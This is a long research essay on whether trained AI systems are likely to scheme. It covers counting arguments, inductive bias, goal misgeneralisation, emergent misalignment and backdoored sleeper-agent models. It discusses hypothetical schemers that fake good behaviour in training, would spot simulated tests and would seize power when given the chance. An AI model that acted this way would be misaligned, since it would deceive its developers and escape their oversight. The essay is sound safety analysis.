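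As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose someone gives equal weight to three biases. One is uniform over functions, one favours short descriptions, and one favours fast computation but penalises length enough to rule out large tables of memorised answers. A trained network then correctly answers 20 yes/no questions it has not seen. Under the uniform bias, the chance of this is $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. Assume the other two biases make it practically certain.

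| Inductive bias | Weight before | Chance of 20 right answers | Weight after | Probability of scheming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over functions | 33.3% | 0.0001% | 0.00005% | 0% |
| Short descriptions | 33.3% | about 100% | 50% | 60% |
| Fast computation | 33.3% | about 100% | 50% | 10% |

The 20 answers almost eliminate the uniform bias and leave the other two equally probable, so the overall probability of scheming is now the average of 60% and 10%, or 35%.

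The probability of scheming was about 23% before the observation, because a network that answers new questions at random does not pursue a goal and so cannot scheme. Evidence of generalisation therefore made scheming more likely, as Hubinger's argument suggests. But someone who thought that the uniform bias made scheming 99% likely would have lowered their estimate from about 56% to 35%. Both estimates end at 35% because the uniform bias no longer affects them.

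There is a general formula for the change. If $S$ stands for scheming, and if $E$ bears on $S$ only through what it reveals about the bias, then

$$P(S\mid E)-P(S)=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_w\big(P_b(E),\,P_b(S)\big)}{P(E)},$$

where the covariance is taken across the biases using their original weights. Generalisation is evidence for scheming if the biases that predict it better also tend to make scheming more likely, and evidence against scheming if they tend to make it less likely. If neither holds, the probability stays the same.

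The tie between the two remaining biases is also an assumption. If the bias towards short descriptions gave each right answer a probability of 99%, and the bias towards fast computation gave it 90%, the 20 answers would shift the weights of the two biases to about 87% and 13%. The probability of scheming would rise to about 54%, even though the network had only answered ordinary questions.

For a single prediction, the mixture acts like one prior that gives scheming a probability of 35%. The two differ when a second system is trained in the same way. If investigators established that the first system was a schemer, the bias towards short descriptions would gain weight, and the probability for the second system would rise to about 53%. If they established that it was not, the probability would fall to about 25%. Someone who treated each system as a separate 35% chance would keep the second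 at 35% after either result. But a schemer would try to pass the investigation, so good behaviour alone could not establish that a system is not a schemer.

### Bob goes golfing

In replying to the parody, Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of arguing that a model might scheme. The first is to assume little about which models SGD favours and argue that, given this uncertainty, scheming deserves real weight. The second is to identify a specific preference, such as simplicity, and argue that it favours schemers. The hazy argument is of the first kind, and Carlsmith defends it by returning to Bob's choice of restaurant.

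Suppose that Bob's town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know only that he ate out on Saturday, Carlsmith thinks we should give a substantial probability to his having eaten at a Chinese restaurant. The town also has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room. Counting these would have suggested that Bob went to the cinema last week, but he played golf because he likes it better. Carlsmith doubts that learning this should much change our view about the restaurant. Similarly, learning that SGD does not overfit need not make scheming improbable if we still don't know which kinds of model SGD tends to produce.

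Carlsmith adds that it may have been reasonable to expect overfitting before anyone had tested for it. Someone who knew all the philosophical problems with the principle of indifference, but nothing about machine learning, should not have been very surprised if SGD had overfitted.

How much the golf matters depends on how the two choices are connected. Suppose, again with invented weights, that there is a 50% chance that Bob always picks a venue at random. Otherwise he follows his tastes, which are equally likely to favour any of the three kinds of restaurant and, independently, any of the three leisure activities. The probability of a Chinese restaurant starts at about 62%. Golf is more likely if Bob follows his tastes, so learning that he chose it lowers the probability to about 46%. If he had gone to the escape room instead, that would have almost ruled out random choice and lowered the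 probability to about 33%.

Generalisation is more like the escape room than the golf. The 20 answers in the earlier example are evidence against the uniform measure by a factor of about a million, so the analogy understates how badly the strict counting argument does. But it supports Carlsmith's main point that rejecting a uniform count does not by itself justify a probability as low as 0.1%. Even when we are sure that Bob doesn't choose at random, the Chinese restaurant still has a probability of a third.

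The 33% depends on treating Bob's possible tastes as equally likely. To improve on that estimate, we would need evidence about his tastes. Carlsmith's example is having seen Bob seek out Mexican restaurants in another city that had many more Chinese ones. The corresponding argument about SGD would be that the absence of overfitting shows that SGD favours models with some property X, which schemers lack.

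Carlsmith asks what property SGD might prefer in models that would make schemers less likely. If SGD prefers "natural" models, someone has to show that schemers are unnatural. If it prefers models that behave similarly in training and testing, schemers might still qualify, since they pursue the same goal in both. Simplicity is the most obvious candidate, but then the question is whether schemers or other models have simpler goals. Carlsmith also asks what any proposed property would predict about systems that learn an unintended goal without scheming.

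This is the right demand. In terms of the formula, Belrose and Pope need a bias that both predicts generalisation well and makes scheming unlikely, and the fact that networks generalise establishes only the first part.

### Do known biases disfavour schemers?

Belrose and Pope do offer evidence about particular biases, and their essay gives four considerations against scheming:

- Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would have difficulty with the chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to involve.
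- Networks prefer low-frequency functions, whose outputs change little when the inputs change. A schemer must change its behaviour dramatically when subtle cues indicate that it could escape.
- Nobody has given a plausible account of an inductive bias that supports scheming. The literature seems to come from speculation about the universal prior, which is very unlike a neural network.
- The parts of the brain that process language are a closer comparison, and they do not pretend to model language in pursuit of a hidden objective.

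The point about depth applies best to a single pass through the network. A system that writes out its reasoning can break a long chain into many short steps, as today's leading models do.

The point about frequency depends on what counts as a small change in the input. Changing one digit in a sum changes the right answer, and adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction, so any useful language model must respond strongly to some small changes. A rare exception hardly affects a function's average sensitivity. Neural networks' known bias towards low frequencies may make a sudden change of behaviour harder to learn, but nobody has measured this for a capable model and a cue it already recognises.

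Hubinger's argument about short descriptions is an attempt to supply the missing account. Belrose and Pope have good reasons to doubt it, but the lack of a proven bias towards scheming is not evidence of a bias against it.

The comparison with the brain is most convincing for models trained only to predict text, and there is some agreement about these models. Hubinger considers deceptive alignment unlikely in them and worries more about later training. Carlsmith's estimate is for goal-directed models trained on a variety of long tasks.

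These four considerations may justify moving weight towards biases that make scheming unlikely, but they are not strong enough to bring the probability of scheming down to 0.1%. If one bias makes scheming 60% likely and all the others rule it out, a probability of 0.1% requires putting no more than 1/600 of the weight on that bias.

Experiments on deception could also change the weights. Hubinger cites *Sleeper Agents*, in which researchers trained models to misbehave in response to a trigger and then gave them safety training. The deceptive reasoning disappeared in small models but survived in large ones. Hubinger first wrote that this result disproved the idea that training naturally removes such reasoning.

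Turner objected that the researchers had put the behaviour in the network themselves. The network might store it differently from deception that arose to serve its own goal, so training might affect it differently. Hubinger conceded that "disprove" was perhaps too strong, but maintained that the results were by far the strongest evidence available at the time. The results bear on whether training removes existing deception, but provide little evidence about how often training produces it.

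Carlsmith would also rather examine evidence about SGD's biases directly, and would be happy to focus less on counting arguments if that evidence showed that SGD disfavours schemers.

### Where the weights come from

A mixture of priors is itself a prior, so someone who was unsure which measure to use still has to choose the weights. Giving every bias the same weight brings back the principle of indifference. In the example, the two surviving biases gave a 35% probability of scheming. If we divide the bias towards short descriptions into two, one for each of two programming languages, and weight all three biases equally, the probability rises to about 43%. If we instead divide the bias towards fast computation into three and weight all four equally, it falls to 22.5%. This is the problem of Bertrand's chord again, applied to the choice of weights, and putting weights on sets of weights would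 only repeat it.

In the comments on the May 2026 post about counting arguments, one commenter accepted that there is no single correct way to describe the space of goals but thought that some descriptions are more principled than others. The commenter asked whether, knowing nothing else, we should give a 50% chance to a superintelligent AI spending its time building anime cat-girls. A measure that made this likely would need a lot of special information built in. The post's author also rejected the 50%, but on the grounds that economic pressures and the culture of AI laboratories seem likely to select against such an outcome.

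Both answers are sensible, but only the author's is about the process that produces the systems. The commenter's answer depends on which measures count as principled. The reviewer of Belrose and Pope's essay relied on a similar judgement in claiming that most goals are misaligned under every reasonable measure. We can always construct a measure that gives the opposite result, so calling a measure "reasonable" needs a justification that doesn't already assume most goals are misaligned.

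Carlsmith points out that indifference reasoning sometimes seems reasonable. If one person in a town of 1,000 is a murderer, it seems reasonable to put the probability that it is a particular resident close to one in a thousand, even though nobody designed the town to make each person equally likely to be guilty, as a manufacturer designs a die. Carlsmith wants critics of indifference to explain such cases, and then to explain why the same reasoning would not support a substantial probability of scheming. One difference is that a town is already divided into people, whereas goals have no natural division, so we can make one kind of goal more numerous by describing it in finer detail.

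Sometimes the choice of prior stops mattering once enough data arrive. Another commenter imagined three people, each starting from a different one of Bertrand's three priors, who receive a stream of random numbers, all smaller than an unknown length describing the chord. They would eventually agree on the length. A reply pointed out that this works because they already agree on what they are measuring. Agreement also requires data that depend on the answer, which training does not provide when a schemer and an aligned system behave identically.

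We can also keep the whole range of probabilities instead of choosing weights. Whatever weights we give the two surviving biases, the probability of scheming stays between 10% and 60%. The post's author mentioned infra-Bayesianism, a theory of decisions under uncertainty that works with sets of priors, as a possible way to do this. It would also explain how someone could accept the bet of a billion dollars against one cent without settling on a single probability. That bet is good at every probability in a range like this one, while an even bet is good at some and bad at others. However, the range depends on which biases we include, and a third bias that made scheming 0.1% likely would extend it.

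The regress stops, at least in principle, at the actual training process, which determines how often each result occurs. The post's author recommends studying that process directly instead of reasoning about the share of possible sample spaces in which friendly goals are rare. Belrose similarly suggested to Hubinger that one could take the Gaussian process that describes very wide random networks and adjust it to reflect training. Hubinger liked this kind of counting argument but replied that it is very hard to connect such low-level properties to something like deception. Belrose asked to see the argument, but nobody in the discussion produced one.

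The main commenter on the May 2026 post illustrated what a count might contribute, using the first numbers that came to mind. The chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly might be one in $10^{9{,}999}$, rising to about 20% after training on text and about 50% after further training. The commenter concluded that counts carry some information but that almost all the work is finding out how training changes the distribution. The numbers support the second claim better than the first, because if training can change the probability that much, the final estimate depends almost entirely on one's beliefs about training.

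### Assuming a capable system

Byrnes raises a different issue, which is what one assumes before counting. People who worry about powerful AI are asking about systems that can already plan far ahead and deceive people effectively, so they assume that training has produced these abilities. Very few of all possible networks have them. A network with random weights doesn't, and neither did GPT-2. One might therefore offer a counting argument against scheming, but Byrnes points out that the rarity of these abilities doesn't matter if we assume them from the start.

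In symbols,

$$P(\text{schemer}\mid\text{capable}) = \frac{P(\text{schemer and capable})}{P(\text{capable})}.$$

Suppose that one random network in $10^{1{,}000}$ is capable, and that half of the capable ones are schemers. The probability that a random network is a schemer, given that it is capable, is 50%, because the factor of $10^{-1{,}000}$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out.

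This also limits what the parody can show. A capable system does well on new examples of the tasks it was trained for, so anyone who assumes capability has already ruled out the networks that the parody predicts. But assuming capability doesn't make every measure usable. If we restrict the uniform measure over functions to those that give the right answers on every test developers might run, the answers on all other inputs are still random. Such a system would be neither aligned nor a schemer, because it would behave incoherently outside the tested range.

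A schemer needs its abilities to work in situations that training never covered, such as a real opportunity to take power. The argument for scheming therefore presupposes that the system's abilities generalise out of distribution, which is more than a good test score shows. It does not presuppose that the behaviour its developers wanted also generalises.

Byrnes thinks a sufficiently capable system could have almost any goal and still perform well in training, because giving the correct answers for now would be the best way to achieve that goal. The agent that learned to move right instead of collecting the coin was far from capable of this. Byrnes agrees that if this kind of scheming is unrealistic for other reasons, counting arguments provide negligible evidence for disaster.

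Greenblatt suggests counting possible goals among the quantities that a capable network computes. To do well in training, the network may have to make many long-range predictions, but it needs to compute a near-perfect match for its reward only once. If one of these quantities became the network's goal at random, that goal would probably be long-term. This is more specific than counting all conceivable goals, since researchers could in principle examine which quantities a network computes. It still assumes that the network has something like a slot for its goal and that training fills it more or less at random.

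Some arguments for scheming assume that trained models are capable but don't require a measure over finished models. Carlsmith notes that Belrose and Pope left out two that depend on the path SGD takes. In one, a system acquires a long-term goal early in training and begins to scheme once it understands its situation. In the other, turning a system into a schemer is the easiest change that gives it the highest possible reward. Both arguments rely partly on the number of goals that lead to scheming, but refuting the strict counting argument does not refute either.

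Turner and Hubinger disagreed about whether scheming deserves serious consideration. Hubinger pointed out that people under selection pressure, such as job applicants and politicians, often misrepresent their motives. Turner replied that a table of memorised answers can be under selection pressure too. Hubinger's comparison works only if training produces goal-directed reasoning like that of people, which is the point in dispute.

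Hubinger then asked what would happen if developers trained systems directly on tasks that require such reasoning. Turner agreed that aggressive training may well produce it in some form, but argued that the worry then comes from the training tasks and doesn't require complicated reasoning about universal priors. Turner objects most to arguments that reach the same conclusion whether a model has only learned to predict text or has also had this later training.

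The assumption of capability also affects the gap between the two sides' headline figures. Carlsmith's 25% applies to goal-directed systems sophisticated enough to scheme, while Belrose and Pope's 0.1% applies to future AI systems in general. If only 40% of future systems met Carlsmith's conditions, and the others could not scheme, the 25% would become 10%. It would fall to 0.1% only if no more than one system in 250 met them. Belrose and Pope doubt that AI systems will have goals in the sense the argument needs, but most of the gap probably reflects disagreement about what training produces in systems capable of scheming.

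## Does a preference for simplicity select the intended goal?

A preference for simplicity selects the intended goal only if no easier rule fits the training data equally well. When one does, trained networks often learn it instead, and tests on inputs similar to the training data do not reveal the difference.

### The coin-collecting agent

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained the agent that learned to go right instead of going for the coin. It played CoinRun, a game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles. They used reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Even after training on 100,000 levels in which only the coin earned a reward, the agent generally ignored a coin in an unfamiliar place and ran on to the end of the level.

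Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent still avoids obstacles competently in the new setting, but its behaviour fits a different goal from the one that earned the reward. An agent that ran into walls would have a different problem, because its abilities would have failed to generalise.

The problem can be hard to see from a success rate. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with a randomly placed coin, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent picked up many coins because they lay on its way, not because it sought them out. It may have beaten the baseline only because it was better at staying alive.

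The training levels fit the rule "go right", but they also fit "go to the wall behind the coin". Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent had learned the second rule by using a wall it could pass through, and it ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. But the agent's critic, the component that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimate just before the wall, and the coin made no noticeable difference to it. Two parts of the same agent had therefore learned different rules from the same levels, and neither was the intended one.

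The same thing happened in three other games:

| What earned the reward | Training levels | Behaviour on altered levels |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the cheese in a maze | The cheese is always in the upper right corner | Goes to that corner |
| Reaching a yellow line in a maze | The line is the only object | Picks a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time |
| Opening chests with keys | There are twice as many chests as keys | Collects every key, although it needs only half of them |

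In the second game, the training levels don't determine whether colour or shape matters. Choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designer intended shape to matter.

Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation requires training levels varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and another goal that coincides with the intended one in training but not elsewhere. Since most realistic tasks meet both conditions, the outcome depends mainly on the inductive bias. They expect agents to learn goals that involve simpler features, or goals that they can make progress on more often, as with collecting keys. They did not measure the complexity of any of these goals, so the simplicity of "go right" is only a plausible explanation of the CoinRun result.

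### How much variety is enough

In CoinRun, placing coins randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that training with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere.

Other games need more varied training levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) varied the share of training levels where the intended goal and the easier one require different behaviour. In a maze with cheese in the corner and in a version of keys and chests, ordinary training kept producing the wrong goal until this share reached about 10%. In a third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough.

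Rare levels have little influence on training because they hardly affect the average score. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. An agent that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops once the agent is within 0.02 of the best possible average, it may stop with this agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this, but their theorem shows only that such an agent could meet the stopping criterion. Whether training finds one depends, again, on inductive bias.

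Their remedy is to choose levels by regret, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score. An agent that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere, so a method that selects levels with high regret will train the agent on the levels it gets wrong. They prove that an agent whose worst regret is close to the minimum will do nearly as well as possible on any mixture of the available levels.

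In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods tested worked when only 1% of training levels distinguished the goals. In keys and chests, one of them did worse than ordinary training because it estimated regret badly. The proof also assumes that developers can train on levels that distinguish the goals and can reward the right behaviour there.

### Does "many ways to perform well" prove too much?

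In an exchange with the reviewer under Belrose and Pope's essay, the sceptic objected that the argument from "many ways to perform well" proves too much, because it also implies that deep learning should fail on many tasks where it already works. The sceptic took the repaired coin agent as a further example. Training presumably produced coin-seeking rather than one of the strange rules that also fit the altered levels because those rules are more complicated.

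The reviewer still thought that unwanted generalisations outweigh wanted ones on any reasonable prior, even for aims more modest than human values as a whole, such as building an AI system that defers to people.

An example with invented program lengths shows how either of them could be right:

| Rules | Length of each | Number of rules | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go right | 30 bits | 1 | $2^{-30}$ |
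| Go to the coin | 40 bits | 1 | $2^{-40}$ |
| Strange rules that also fit the altered levels | 80 bits | $2^{20}$ | $2^{-60}$ |

In the sceptic's case, "go right" has 1,024 times the weight of the intended rule, "go to the coin", while the coin is always on the right. Once the altered levels rule out "go right", the intended rule has about a million times the weight of all the strange rules together. In the reviewer's case, the intended rule would take 70 bits and have a weight of $2^{-70}$, so the strange rules would outweigh it by 1,024 to 1 even after the alteration.

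The disagreement is therefore about how complex the intended goal is compared with the alternatives, by whatever measure of complexity matches the network's bias. A coin is a simple target. Deep learning's successes refute the claim that training never produces what developers want, but most come from tasks where developers can check the results. The sceptic accepted that none of this makes alignment easy.

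The original failure also needed only one easy rule, so one can expect misgeneralisation without any counting argument about bad rules.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a broader case for optimism in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They argue that many goals could lead an AI to act friendly, and that most of these would turn out badly if the AI pursued them hard. Barnett and colleagues parody this argument by pointing out that most possible reasons for bringing homemade cookies to the office aren't generous either, yet nobody concludes from this that a colleague who brings them is probably a poisoner.

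The parody is a good objection to an argument that relies only on counting. It is less convincing as reassurance, because we already know a lot, independently of any count, about why people bring cookies to work.

Barnett and colleagues also argue that "You do get what you train for". Evolution can influence a brain only through the genome, while gradient descent adjusts every weight directly, so they expect a much closer link between training data and behaviour. The coin agent is a counterexample to a strong version of this claim. Gradient descent adjusted all of its weights, and the reward was exactly what the designers intended. But going right and going to the coin produced the same behaviour in training, so gradient descent had no error to correct.

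### Shortcuts

Image classifiers have a similar problem, known as shortcut learning. Colour is enough to tell most photographs of white swans from photographs of bears, but a classifier that relies on it will fail on polar bears.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) studied this with artificial data whose features differ in complexity. Each feature is a number that is enough on its own to predict the label perfectly. A single cut separates the two classes on the simple feature. On each complex feature, the classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four cuts.

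The networks used only the simple feature, although using all the features would have made them harder to fool. Even with 249 complex features and one simple feature, scrambling all the complex ones had no effect on how well the network ranked the examples, while scrambling the simple one reduced its ranking to chance. In another experiment, each image showed a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when it could not rely on the digit.

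A preference for simplicity can even hurt performance on data like the training data. Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with a simple feature that predicted only 95% of labels and complex features, each with seven bands, that predicted labels perfectly. The networks still used only the simple feature and reached about 95% test accuracy, and trying many training settings didn't help. With the simple feature removed, the same networks reached 100%.

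Shah and colleagues built these data sets to bring out the effect, and their measure of simplicity, the number of cuts, is only one of many proxies for complexity. But the results show that the bias that prevents overfitting can also make a network ignore most of the evidence for the right answer.

### When more data changes the rule

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose a way to predict when a network will give up a shortcut. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the labels of $N$ training examples in as few bits as possible. The description has two parts, the rule itself and whatever information the rule leaves out:

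$$J(p) = L(p) + N\,\ell(p).$$

Here $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule $p$, and $\ell(p)$ is the average number of further bits needed to specify each label given the rule. A perfect rule has $\ell = 0$, and a rule that always leaves two labels equally likely has $\ell = 1$.

A shortcut has a small $L$ and a larger $\ell$. A richer rule costs more to describe but saves bits on every example. Setting the two totals equal gives the amount of data at which the richer rule becomes the better choice:

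$$N^* = \frac{L(\text{rich}) - L(\text{shortcut})}{\ell(\text{shortcut}) - \ell(\text{rich})}.$$

Marty and colleagues tested this by training a network to classify coloured handwritten digits as below 5 or at least 5. The shape always determined the answer, but the colour also matched it 75% of the time. Given the colour, each label still takes about 0.81 bits to encode. If the shape rule took 500 bits more to describe than the colour rule (an invented figure), the network should switch from colour to shape at about 616 examples. A more reliable shortcut would take more data to overcome. If the colour matched the answer 90% of the time, each label would take only 0.47 bits, and the switch would come at about 1,066 examples.

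More data can also make generalisation worse. In a second task, the experimenters flipped 15% of the labels, so shape predicted the label only 85% of the time. Each image also had one of 100 pixel patterns along one edge. The pattern showed how colour was related to the label, so pattern and colour together gave the label exactly. A network has to memorise the patterns to use them. As predicted, the networks relied on shape at intermediate amounts of data and switched to pattern and colour when they had more. The rule using pattern and colour is more accurate on images from the training source but useless on images with new patterns.

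To estimate $L$, Marty and colleagues trained networks on one feature at a time with growing amounts of data, and added up the extra bits needed to encode the labels before the predictions reached their final quality. A rule is therefore simple in their sense if this kind of network learns it from few examples. Across all their tasks, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

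This measure assumes that networks learn colours faster than shapes and doesn't explain why. It does make a testable prediction about which feature a network will use when several are available. The evidence comes from small networks trained on simple images, and the theory assumes that each rule uses a separate set of features. In the experiments, the networks moved gradually from one feature to the other.

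The formula suggests another explanation for the noisy-data result in Shah's experiment. The simple feature gave no information about 10% of the points and perfect information about the rest, so it left only 0.1 bits per label unexplained. If the complex rule took 10,000 more bits to specify, a network would need 100,000 examples before the rule was worth learning. The networks may have relied on the worse feature because they had too little data, rather than because of a permanent preference for it.

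But when two rules both fit perfectly, the denominator is zero and no amount of data produces a switch. This matches the original CoinRun experiment, although the theory concerns labelled examples, not reinforcement learning. Training on another million levels with the coin at the right-hand end would not favour the goal of reaching the coin over the goal of reaching the right-hand end.

### Narrow training with broad effects

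Training a language model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on very different ones. As Li, Dai and colleagues recount in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Betley and colleagues discovered this by accident. They fine-tuned language models to write insecure code, and the models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

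Later work made the effect easier to study. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports models that give coherent answers 99% of the time, up from 67% before, and finds the effect in models with only half a billion weights. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues found in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* that the effect can also arise when developers train a model to stop refusing requests in one area, such as cybersecurity.

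A model trained on examples of risky financial advice could become harmful only when the subject is finance, or harmful in general. Both solutions fit the examples. The narrow one needs a condition that limits the bad behaviour to finance, so one might expect a preference for simplicity to favour the general one.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a direct comparison by Soligo and colleagues, who found the general solution much easier to reach, judging by its efficiency and stability. A solution is efficient if it achieves a low training error with a small change to the weights, and stable if disturbing the weights raises the error only a little. Gradient descent starting from a trained model should reach an efficient solution sooner, and a stable solution probably occupies a larger volume of weight space.

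In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues looked for the narrow solution in another way. They fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, using 29 learning schedules that varied the size of the training steps, hoping that some would reach a different solution. None gave clearly better behaviour on other subjects at a similar or lower training error. In most cases, the better a model fitted the narrow data, the more harmful it became elsewhere. This agrees with Soligo's result, but it covers one model and one subject, and all the runs may have reached much the same solution.

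But a model that learns the general solution is more harmful on some questions than on others. Li and colleagues tested six models on 822 questions from real users, chosen because a harmful answer was possible. Before the narrow training, they measured how far the model's internal activity for each question was from its average for the training data. The further away a question was, the less harmful the answer became after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. They reported the best layer in each model and averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions, which probably makes the correlation look stronger than it would be for single questions.

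They also rewrote the training data in another format without changing the content, for example by turning medical advice into code that returns the same advice. This reduced the effect by 52.5% on average. If the models were learning an abstract rule about doing harm, the format shouldn't matter that much.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) goes further and argues that the effect is brittle. In its first experiments, a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but this was largely due to a difference in answer length. When the lengths were equalised, the models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour.

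Part of the effect may come from further training itself rather than generalisation from harmful content, since any further training might partly erase what a model learned in its earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public website. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most upvoted ones caused some too.

These experiments are therefore evidence of a preference for broad solutions over narrow ones, but the breadth depends on which inputs the original model treats as similar. That similarity comes from earlier training on huge amounts of text, so they provide little evidence about the bias of a network with random weights. They also don't measure the description length of either solution.

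### Do networks generalise the way humans want?

Belrose and Pope wrote that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalise the way humans want, since it would otherwise have no economic value. A commenter called this very misleading, arguing that the bias almost certainly has nothing to do with what people want, but that people have become fairly good at predicting it. On this account, when a system behaves badly on new inputs, its developers guess that the data lack variety in some respect, collect better data and try again, so the final system does what they want partly because of these changes to the data.

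Looking at how models generalise before anyone corrects the data can separate the two explanations, but the results are mixed. Assistants whose instruction training was in English also follow instructions in other languages, as the sceptic pointed out. But the coin agent learned the wrong goal at first, and developers could repair it only because they knew what to vary. Emergent misalignment is evidence against both explanations in their strong forms, because developers don't want it and *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* cites a survey in which experts found it highly unexpected.

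Barnett and colleagues' own account of progress fits the commenter's explanation well. They write that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, observed problems and fixed these in later versions. They take this as a reason to expect the process to keep working.

Human skill can't be the whole explanation either, because no choice of examples would help a learner with a uniform measure over functions to generalise. The agent that saw a randomly placed coin in 2% of its levels learned to find coins in levels it had never seen, and no one could have put that ability into the data by hand. So networks have a bias that people can use, but to get a particular goal, people have to notice when the result is wrong.

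Li's distance measure suggests that developers can predict the result without relying on intuition, because they can calculate the distance before training. But someone still has to think of the right questions to measure.

### What the results mean for scheming

None of these experiments measures scheming. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimisation, in which a model learns to search for ways to achieve an objective, as a schemer would. The coin agent's failure was obvious as soon as someone moved the coin, and the language models in the fine-tuning experiments gave their harmful answers openly.

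In Carlsmith's terms, the coin agent is misaligned but not a schemer, because it learned a close correlate of the intended goal. If training usually finds an easy correlate first, unintended goals are more likely, but scheming could be less likely because the correlate already earns a high reward. The effect on scheming depends on whether the correlate keeps earning a high reward as tasks become harder and developers remove the shortcuts.

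The preference for broad solutions does not clearly count against schemers. A schemer behaves well in some situations and badly in others, but it could work out when to behave well, so it would not need a separate condition as the model that gives harmful advice only about finance would. The fine-tuning experiments did not involve a choice between solutions of this kind.

The fix that worked for the coin is harder to apply to a schemer. Developers would need training situations in which a schemer and an aligned system behave differently, such as an opportunity to take power. They can't safely offer a real opportunity, and a capable schemer might recognise a simulated one and behave well. The guarantee from minimising regret covers only situations that training can include, which excludes any in which the system can tell that it is no longer in training.
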